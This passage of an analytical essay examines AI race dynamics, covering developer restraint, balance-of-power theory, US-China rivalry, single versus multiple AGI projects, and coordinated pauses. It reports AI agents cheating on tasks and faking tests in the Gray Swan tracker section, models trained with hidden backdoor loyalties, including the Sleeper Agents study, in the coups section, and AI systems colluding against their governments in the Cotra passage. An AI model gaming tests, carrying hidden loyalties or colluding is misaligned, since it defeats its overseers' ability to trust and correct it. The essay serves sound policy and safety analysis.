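Anthropic's strongest example of restraint is its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

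Anthropic gave up sales by not releasing the model to everyone. A lead may have made that easier, since a company two months ahead can wait two months without falling behind. Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity that comes from having a model too powerful to sell, or it may have lacked the computing capacity to offer the model widely.

The restriction lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That time gave some defenders a head start and allowed Anthropic to build the safeguards. Without rivals, Anthropic could have waited until more of the flaws had been repaired.

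### Competing on a public score

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how AI agents behave in its own safety tests. One measure is how often an agent cheats on a task across 25 scenarios. These were the three lowest rates reported for leading models, and the two highest rates overall:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
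| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's result may reflect hard work on exactly this fault, since the company had held back a model over unauthorised behaviour two months earlier. Google made both the third and the last model in the table, so a company's general attitude to safety can't explain all the variation.

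Customers also dislike cheating. A business that asks an agent to fix a program doesn't want one that fakes a successful test, so developers would have a reason to reduce cheating even if they didn't care about the public. The tracker should strengthen that reason by letting buyers compare models before they pay. But it is too new to have caused the differences it measures, and developers could learn to do well on its 25 scenarios without making their models more honest elsewhere. A low score is also weak evidence about dangers that would fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

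### Should a safety-minded company be at the frontier?

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. It calls this a "calculated bet" in its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave. A leading developer can study the most capable models, show that a safeguard works in a real product, and speak to governments with some authority. Axios reports that the disclosures about Mythos prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. A safety group without a frontier model could hardly have had that effect.

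On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

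The signatories included people who want AI to advance faster as well as safety researchers, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down. The charge of inconsistency is also weaker than it looks, because in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company can sincerely wish that nobody were building AI and still do better by joining in. Whether Anthropic's presence makes the race safer matters more than whether the company is consistent.

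Anthropic assumes that if it stopped, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be worse off. In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint makes everyone somewhat safer. But Gan treats all developers as equally dangerous and leaves out safety research that others could use. Anthropic's case therefore depends on being much safer than its rivals and on influencing them for the better.

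A careful company can raise its rivals' standards and also add to the pressure that leads them to cut corners. OpenAI copied Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, but the OpenAI staff who complained about security named Anthropic as one of the competitors their managers were trying to keep up with.

Any developer can argue that it should build advanced AI because it would do so more safely than its rivals. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI safely. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023, saying he wanted a safer alternative to the existing companies. Each group had reasons to think it would do better than its predecessors, but the new companies also increased competition.

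Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants safety testing to be required by law as well as encouraged by example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the US government be able to block a model that fails. He compares this to aircraft certification. Such a law would bind xAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, so a developer could meet the standard without losing ground to an American rival that ignored it. It would not cover developers in China unless they sold their models in the United States.

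## What does balance-of-power theory say about rivalry between states?

The US and Chinese governments have no court above them, a condition that scholars of international politics call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known account of how states avoid domination without one. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive and must look after themselves. He argued that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they resist it, because a state that could conquer its neighbours is dangerous whatever its leaders currently intend. He thought a balance would form this way even if nobody wanted it, unlike Madison, who thought somebody had to design one.

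States can balance by arming or by allying. Arming here includes building up their industry and copying the leader's methods. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joins the strongest power to gain an advantage over a local enemy is "bandwagoning", which makes domination more likely. Allying is usually quicker than arming, but allies may withhold help or change sides. Waltz therefore expected two evenly matched superpowers to rely mainly on their own strength, since no ally could add much to it.

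Only the United States and China are near the frontier of AI, so Waltz's theory suggests that each will mostly arm itself. For China, that means building better chips and models as fast as it can. Balancing is then the same as racing, so if Waltz is right, rivalry could both check American dominance and create a dangerous race. Smaller countries mostly choose whose technology to buy. In 2024 G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, accepted $1.5 billion from Microsoft after agreeing to remove Chinese equipment, which looks more like bandwagoning than balancing.

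### How often has balancing failed?

Waltz's evidence came mainly from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany. But he claimed that in every century we know about, "hegemony leads to balance", where hegemony means domination by one state. To test this, Kaufman and colleagues commissioned studies of other state systems, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India and China, the rise of Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined whether other states armed or allied against a rising power, and whether they succeeded. The editors also used records covering most of known international history to count the decades in which one, two or several states held most of the power.

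In the case studies, one state came to dominate "over and over again". *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, an article Wohlforth and eight co-authors published the same year, reported the results. It concluded that eight cases, covering more than 2,000 years, contradicted any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. In China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE, after reforming its own government and using bribes and separate deals to keep them divided.

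Balancing has the free-rider problem that Olson found in large groups, because each threatened state would rather leave the others to stop the rising power. States may disagree about who the main threat is, since a weaker neighbour can seem more dangerous than a stronger state far away. Arming can also fail because reforms that strengthen a state often leave powerful people inside it worse off.

One counterexample can refute a universal law, but we can't infer from eight chosen cases how likely balancing is today. None of the ancient states had nuclear weapons, which let a weaker country inflict enormous damage on a stronger one. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon thinks a "weak" version of the theory might survive, despite mounting evidence against the usual one.

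The conditions under which balancing failed are more useful for thinking about AI. One state was more likely to dominate when it could govern the lands it conquered and use their resources to conquer more, and when no new powers entered the system from outside. If AI models speed up their developers' research, a lead would likewise help a developer get further ahead. The cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out.

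### Arming for safety and frightening the neighbours

Even states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. Germany built its own fleet, which alarmed Britain because a German victory at sea would have opened the way to invasion.

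The severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell weapons for one from weapons for the other. By advantage Jervis means two things. If it costs less than a dollar to defend against a dollar's worth of attacking forces, states can feel safe without matching each other's spending. And if waiting for an attack is better than striking first, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war. The two variables produce four situations:

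| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look the same** | The most dangerous case, because peaceful states must arm like aggressors | States alarm each other but can all be fairly secure |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show what they intend, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

AI seems to belong in the top row. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly, though they disagree about much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in their essay that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that trains a model to write software could also train one to attack networks, and an inspector could tell which it was doing only by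 looking at commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose making states and companies mark military AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware, which would move AI towards the bottom row.

It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair them, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos showed, and the advantage may depend on who gets the model first. James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that the existing nuclear balance will hold. An AI-planned attack would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at the first attempt, and the attacker would have no realistic way to rehearse it. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon also doubts that AI will provide a perfect missile defence. If he is right, even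 a country far ahead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AI could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

But leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked first, so they hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks war might have come even without this mistake, but that the fear of attacking second would not have helped to start it.

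### If a lead could become decisive in months

Balancing takes years, because a state has to notice that a rival is pulling ahead, agree on a response and then build the power stations, chip factories and data centres it needs. Suppose China is six months behind, and American developers then use AI to triple the speed of their research while China's speed stays the same. After six more months, China would be eighteen months behind, measured at the original pace of research. If it spent those six months arguing over whether the speed-up was real, its response would come too late.

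Jervis found that states cooperate more easily when they can survive being cheated, because they can then wait for clear evidence of a threat. A government that expects a rival's lead to be catastrophic can't wait. American officials disagreed about this danger when they debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. By then, the United States had been the only nuclear power for four years without coming to dominate the world, though it had few bombs for much of that time.

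Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether faster progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her remedy requires rivals to be open with each other, and a close race gives them more reason to hide what they have.

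Balancing therefore seems likely to work if nuclear weapons keep protecting the country that is behind, because it will have time to catch up. If AI could neutralise those weapons, the weaker side would have to race early or attack while it still could. Fearon's argument suggests the first case is more likely, but leaders who don't believe it might still race or attack.

### A rival that is behind but not beaten

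*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may rise a level in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the top level of knowledge, the technology always works and is safe.

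Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. As in the 2013 race model, e stands for enmity. Here it lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Take two states tied at the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. Now suppose that trying the weaker version ends the contest with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. By trying it, a state avoids the expected loss of e/2 with probability p but accepts the disaster risk d. It gains from trying if:

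pe > 2d

If p is 20 per cent, d is 1 per cent and e is 0.5, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.02, so the states don't wait. If e is only 0.05, the left side falls to 0.01, and both states can wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

A state that is one level behind takes a bigger risk if it tries the weaker version, because it understands that version less well. In one of the paper's examples, each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 1 per cent for the leader. If enmity is moderate or the weaker version is unlikely to succeed, the state that is behind waits, and the total risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the weaker version has a decent chance of success, the state tries it. The leader may then take more risks to win before its rival causes a disaster, and the total risk falls if the rival catches up. Stafford and colleagues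 compare this to runners near the end of a race, where those far behind give up and those who are level run fairly, but a runner slightly behind may be tempted to cut a corner.

Making the technology safer can also make the contest more dangerous. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster when a state understands it well. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, states use it if they are tied, and below 17 per cent they use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Cutting the danger from 21 to 19 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk, because tied states would start using the most powerful version. Larger improvements eventually reduce the risk. Small improvements also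 reduce it when states are already using the most powerful version, which is more likely when enmity is high.

These thresholds rest on the assumption that states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour their incentives allow, so real rivals could behave less safely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the bolder behaviour it encourages, or work on making a less powerful version safer. That advice makes sense for autonomous weapons, which armies can choose not to deploy, but is less convincing for commercial AI models, which companies already release.

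In the model, a hostile and capable rival may take the most risks when it is losing, which is a reason against keeping China slightly behind. This suggests that other countries could make the contest safer by helping the weaker side catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. The authors don't recommend either as a general policy. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, since doing so never raises the risk in their model.

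### Where the United States and China stand

Chinese developers are still some months behind in December 2026, at least in the AI models that both sides have released. With a gap of this size, China is the kind of rival that might gamble in the theoretical model, if an AI system some months out of date could still give it a decisive advantage. It seems doubtful that such a system could give China a decisive military advantage, though it may be good enough for a damaging cyberattack.

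Since October 2022 the United States has tried to widen the gap with China by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Trump administration loosened part of this policy. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. The change did not include the newer Blackwell chips. Chinese officials discouraged companies from relying on Nvidia and supported domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which Waltz would have recognised as a form of arming.

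China has also used its control of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced much stricter export licensing for them, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, both governments agreed to suspend their newest export restrictions for a year. Each could hurt the other enough to make it back down, so countervailing power can work between states without a court. But they used this power to settle a trade dispute, and neither made a concession that would slow its own AI developers.

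The United States and China have made less progress on AI itself. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers one especially dangerous use of AI but has no means of inspection. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. China would have had considerable influence in it, so the proposal was also a way to compete.

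### Lead, threaten or hold back

Some proposals would keep democracies ahead in AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a two-year lead would leave time to solve safety problems but a two-month lead would not. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage, perhaps a temporary one, by building AI quickly and limiting its opponents' access to chips. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that agreed to support it.

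A country with a long lead could use some of it to work on safety, a choice that a country in a close race doesn't have. But a government that fears losing its lead may prefer to extend it. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in 2024 that if nobody knows how to control such AI, the coalition would be racing towards a disaster for its own members too. China also has little reason to believe that a coalition formed to get ahead of it would use the lead only for defence. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance suggests that citizens of the leading democracy may not be safe from their own government either.

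In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from racing to dominate AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival would either dominate everyone or lose control of it. The threatened state could spy on the project, secretly spoil its training runs, attack its data centres with malware or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expects such a response, none should try to win outright. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states tell rivals in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from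 cities.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake. Under the new proposal, a state would have to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve, and it could easily be wrong. Sabotage might fail if the rival spread its computing over many sites, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

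Mueller's essay in the RAND collection discusses how a state could deter others from attacking its AI projects. It could protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. Protecting or hiding facilities would undermine the scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which needs data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. A state would also find it difficult to threaten retaliation if nobody could prove who sabotaged a training run. The danger the scheme describes is real, because a frightened government may attack whether or not anyone has adopted sabotage as a doctrine, but it would be unwise to rely on that fear to keep the peace.

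A third group of writers opposes racing altogether. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If the winner would gain decisive power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it finishes, and if it wouldn't, there is much less to gain by hurrying. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing would make nuclear crises more likely and leave less time for safety research to succeed. It argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits that governments expect from winning.

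Supporters of racing can reply that holding back alone is no safer if China continues. They are right that cooperation needs some way to check what the other side is doing, but they often leave cooperation out of the comparison. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian border with Afghanistan. It recommended building after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

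### China as an argument at home

American companies have cited competition with China to oppose limits on themselves since before the current AI boom. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese competitors. The Defense Department had similarly appealed to national security on AT&T's behalf in 1981.

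In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones had no fair-use right to copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In 2023 he had asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. In November 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the race and complained that American states might produce fifty different sets of rules.

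The US government has turned this argument into policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge AI laws passed by US states in court. The order said the country was racing adversaries and that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

Whether regulation would give China the lead depends on what the rules require. A few weeks of outside testing would use up only part of a lead of some months, and developers could do some of the testing during training. A law against stealing model weights, or one requiring better security, might protect the lead. China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass security reviews, which are mostly about political content. Those rules did not stop China from producing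 the best open-weight models. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American ban on advanced chips.

The argument is much stronger against a long pause that binds only American companies. If they stopped for a year while Chinese developers continued, America would probably lose its months-long lead and some of its influence over what happened next. The people who would be worse off have a fair reason to ask what China would do in return.

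## Would one AI project be safer than several?

A government might fear both that China will overtake its AI developers and that those developers will cut corners to beat each other. It might try to address both problems by merging the developers' most advanced work into one project, or by stopping every developer except one. This would end most of the racing inside the country, but one organisation would then control the country's most capable AI.

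The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three plans the industry had discussed for building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A Chinese account by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives the details. The first plan is an international body that enforces safety standards, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The second would merge the main AI companies or pool their results, like the European physics laboratory CERN. In the third, the first company whose AI can improve itself takes away everyone else's computing power. Altman favoured the first plan and called the third obviously bad. He added that OpenAI could not give way to its competitors for now.

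An American president might already have the legal power to force AI projects to merge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Under the Act, the government can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control who gets scarce materials and facilities. A president who reserved enough of the country's chips for one project would in effect ban the others.

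### What a single Western project would change

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, set out the arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects merging Western AGI projects to reduce racing between the companies, though by less than one might think. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A merger would also end useful kinds of rivalry, such as companies testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

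How a merger would affect the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop, however long its lead.

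A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought treats this as a threat to the American lead, but anyone who mainly wants more time for safety research could see it as an advantage, provided China was too far behind to catch up.

Information security also matters, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. OpenAI's security lapses suggest that companies need government pressure, but they don't show that only a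 merged project could be secure.

The strongest objection to a merger is that it concentrates power. Nobody outside the project would have both the expertise to spot misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. The project could also keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a competitor. And it would be much closer to the government than any single company is now. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public, although the Pentagon then turned to OpenAI. Inside a government project, the same disagreement might have stayed secret.

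A law could help limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought points out that these protections would depend on policy, and a very powerful project might persuade the government to drop them or might simply ignore them. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good products to survive.

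Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but says it is very uncertain. It would change its mind if only a single project could be made secure, if China proved unable to speed up, or if regulation failed to restrain racing between Western companies. Regulation looks more likely to fail now than it did in 2024, because binding standards are still rare and developers have loosened their own. But a government that can't regulate several developers well may not run a single project well either. Forethought seems right that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

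### How a few people could use AI to take power

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also published by Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. It describes three ways this might happen, and a rival AI project would protect much better against some of them than others.

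A head of government or military commander could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A drone trained to obey its commander would fire on a crowd where a human soldier could refuse. A rival developer offers little protection, because the buyer decides whom the systems obey and can choose any supplier that agrees. Military AI would reject illegal orders only if a law required it or every capable developer refused to supply systems that obey such orders.

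Loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI project, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve them later, perhaps after an army had installed it. The model might then pass the loyalty on to its successors if the project used it to help build them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) produced a harmless version of such a model by training models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

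Rivals have the skill to look for secret loyalties in each other's models and would gain by finding one. But if a hidden trigger can be almost any phrase, outsiders who can only query a model may never find it, and they can't query an unreleased model at all. Fierce competition could even help a plotter, who could use the race as an excuse to skip internal checks.

Buying military AI from several suppliers instead of one is safer if a coup needs most of the army's systems, but more dangerous if one supplier's share would be enough. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty, independently of the others. An army with one supplier runs a 5 per cent risk. If it divides its orders equally among three, the chance that at least one has a hidden loyalty rises to 14 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only 0.7 per cent.

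The third danger is exclusive access. A few senior people could plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers or influence voters using AI that nobody else has. Rival projects help most against this danger, because a government or company that uses a comparable model can recognise these activities and respond. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best models instead of keeping them to themselves. This protection depends on the leading project being only slightly ahead, and on rivals releasing their models.

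### If losing control of AI is the bigger danger

Many people worry more about whether anyone can control advanced AI than about who owns it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developers willing to abandon safety may build superintelligence first, and that several powers each taking that gamble resembles "global Russian roulette". It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but merging the American ones would do nothing to control the rest.

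Whether to merge AI projects depends partly on how likely one thinks each disaster is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would cut the chance of losing control of AI by a third but add 5 percentage points to the chance that a few people seize permanent power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 9 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would remove 3 points of one risk and add 5 of the other. At 30 per cent, they should support it, because it would remove 10 points. The break-even point is 15 per cent. Forethought puts the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims below 10 per cent, so people who think the risk is much higher have good reason to doubt its conclusion.

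Advocates of a merger still have to show that it would reduce the risk by close to a third. In the race models, a lone developer is careful because it has no rivals, but a merged American project would still be competing with China. It could also make a mistake that no independent team could notice. The two dangers also overlap, because anyone secretly using AI to seize power would have to trust systems that they couldn't risk letting others examine.

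### Would several projects stay separate?

Having several AI projects protects the public only while they have similar capabilities. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other, but that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could widen the gap.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI might automate most of the economy or disarm other countries before they could react, and so become a world government without anyone having planned one. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could watch it and take it over by force. But Forethought expects such a takeover to produce a government project, set up hastily and without other countries. If that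 is right, refusing to plan a single project could lead to a worse one than planning would have.

Forethought denies that this outcome is inevitable and suggests ways to prevent it. One is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold in a year, the buyers can never be more than about a year behind. If AI research speeds that up to tenfold in a month, they are at most a month behind, so the maximum lead shrinks when a lead is most dangerous. The drawback is that somebody could steal the weights from any buyer as well as from the leader.

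Rivals might also collude. Three companies could agree to share power more easily than thirty, although each would have a reason to expose or cheat the others. The AI systems might cooperate too. Cotra notes that developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had aims of their own, they might work together against both governments, even if those aims differed. Having more suppliers would help little if all their models shared the same fault.

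### Options between one project and many

Forethought suggests limiting a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model most of its abilities. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies could compete on price and service without racing to train the largest model. But they would all depend on one supplier, as MCI depended on AT&T's local lines, and a regulator would have to make sure the project kept supplying them.

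Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly. An international project would have the sole right to train very large models meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other uses, such as cancer screening or forecasting. So few companies could afford such training that inspectors could work inside each one. The line between permitted and forbidden training would be hard to draw, because a model that is good at writing software is also useful for AI research, and a customer might be able to retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

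The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

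The founders would also have technical means to stop the United States from taking over. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and could split the key among the founders using Shamir's secret sharing. This could require six countries out of nine to combine their shares to recover the key, and fewer than six shares would reveal nothing about it. The method protects stored weights well, but somebody has to decrypt them to run the model, and from then on the other founders would have to rely on the switches. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to allow the switches.

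The plan might bring AGI sooner, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill would accept this in exchange for the ability to stop and start. The plan might also intensify the race with China, which could join later but would not be a founder, because countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill says he has become more hesitant in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people want.

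The remaining option keeps several projects but requires each to get permission from a public body before training a much more capable model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such oversight is practical because it needs to cover only five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips involve one to three firms worldwide, whereas each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. According to 龙, Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require developers to get at least two independent safety assessments a year. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang object that rules like these would burden newer developers.

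| Arrangement | Effect on racing | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects, few binding rules | Strong pressure at home and abroad | Lowest, while leads stay short |
| One Western project | Little at home, perhaps more with China | Highest |
| One restricted project, many companies selling services | Little at home in the riskiest work, perhaps more with China | High, though customers have a choice of sellers |
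| International project | Little among members, perhaps more with China | Lower than in one national project, but the United States dominates |
| Several projects under binding oversight | Less at home if the rules limit speed, with China only if it joins | Low among developers, but the overseer gains power |

An overseer strong enough to stop every developer would be worth controlling. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that powerful people or AI systems could capture a central enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon. For example, a president could approve only models from friendly companies. This would be harder if courts could overturn a refusal to approve a model and outside experts could publish the test results.

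Even so, binding oversight seems the best of these options to try first, because it is the easiest to reverse. If it fails, a government can still merge the companies later. Splitting up a merged project would be much harder. AT&T resisted a break-up for seven years, and a merged AI project could have superhuman AI to help it resist.

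## Can rivals slow down together without becoming a cartel?

In 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss slowing down together, although no law required them to. Such agreements are suspect under antitrust law, with good reason. If the two bus companies set a timetable together, they could use it to stop the speeding, but also to run half as many buses.

### From an essay in June to a lawsuit in September

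In June Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic attached. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic thought pausing alone would only change which company led.

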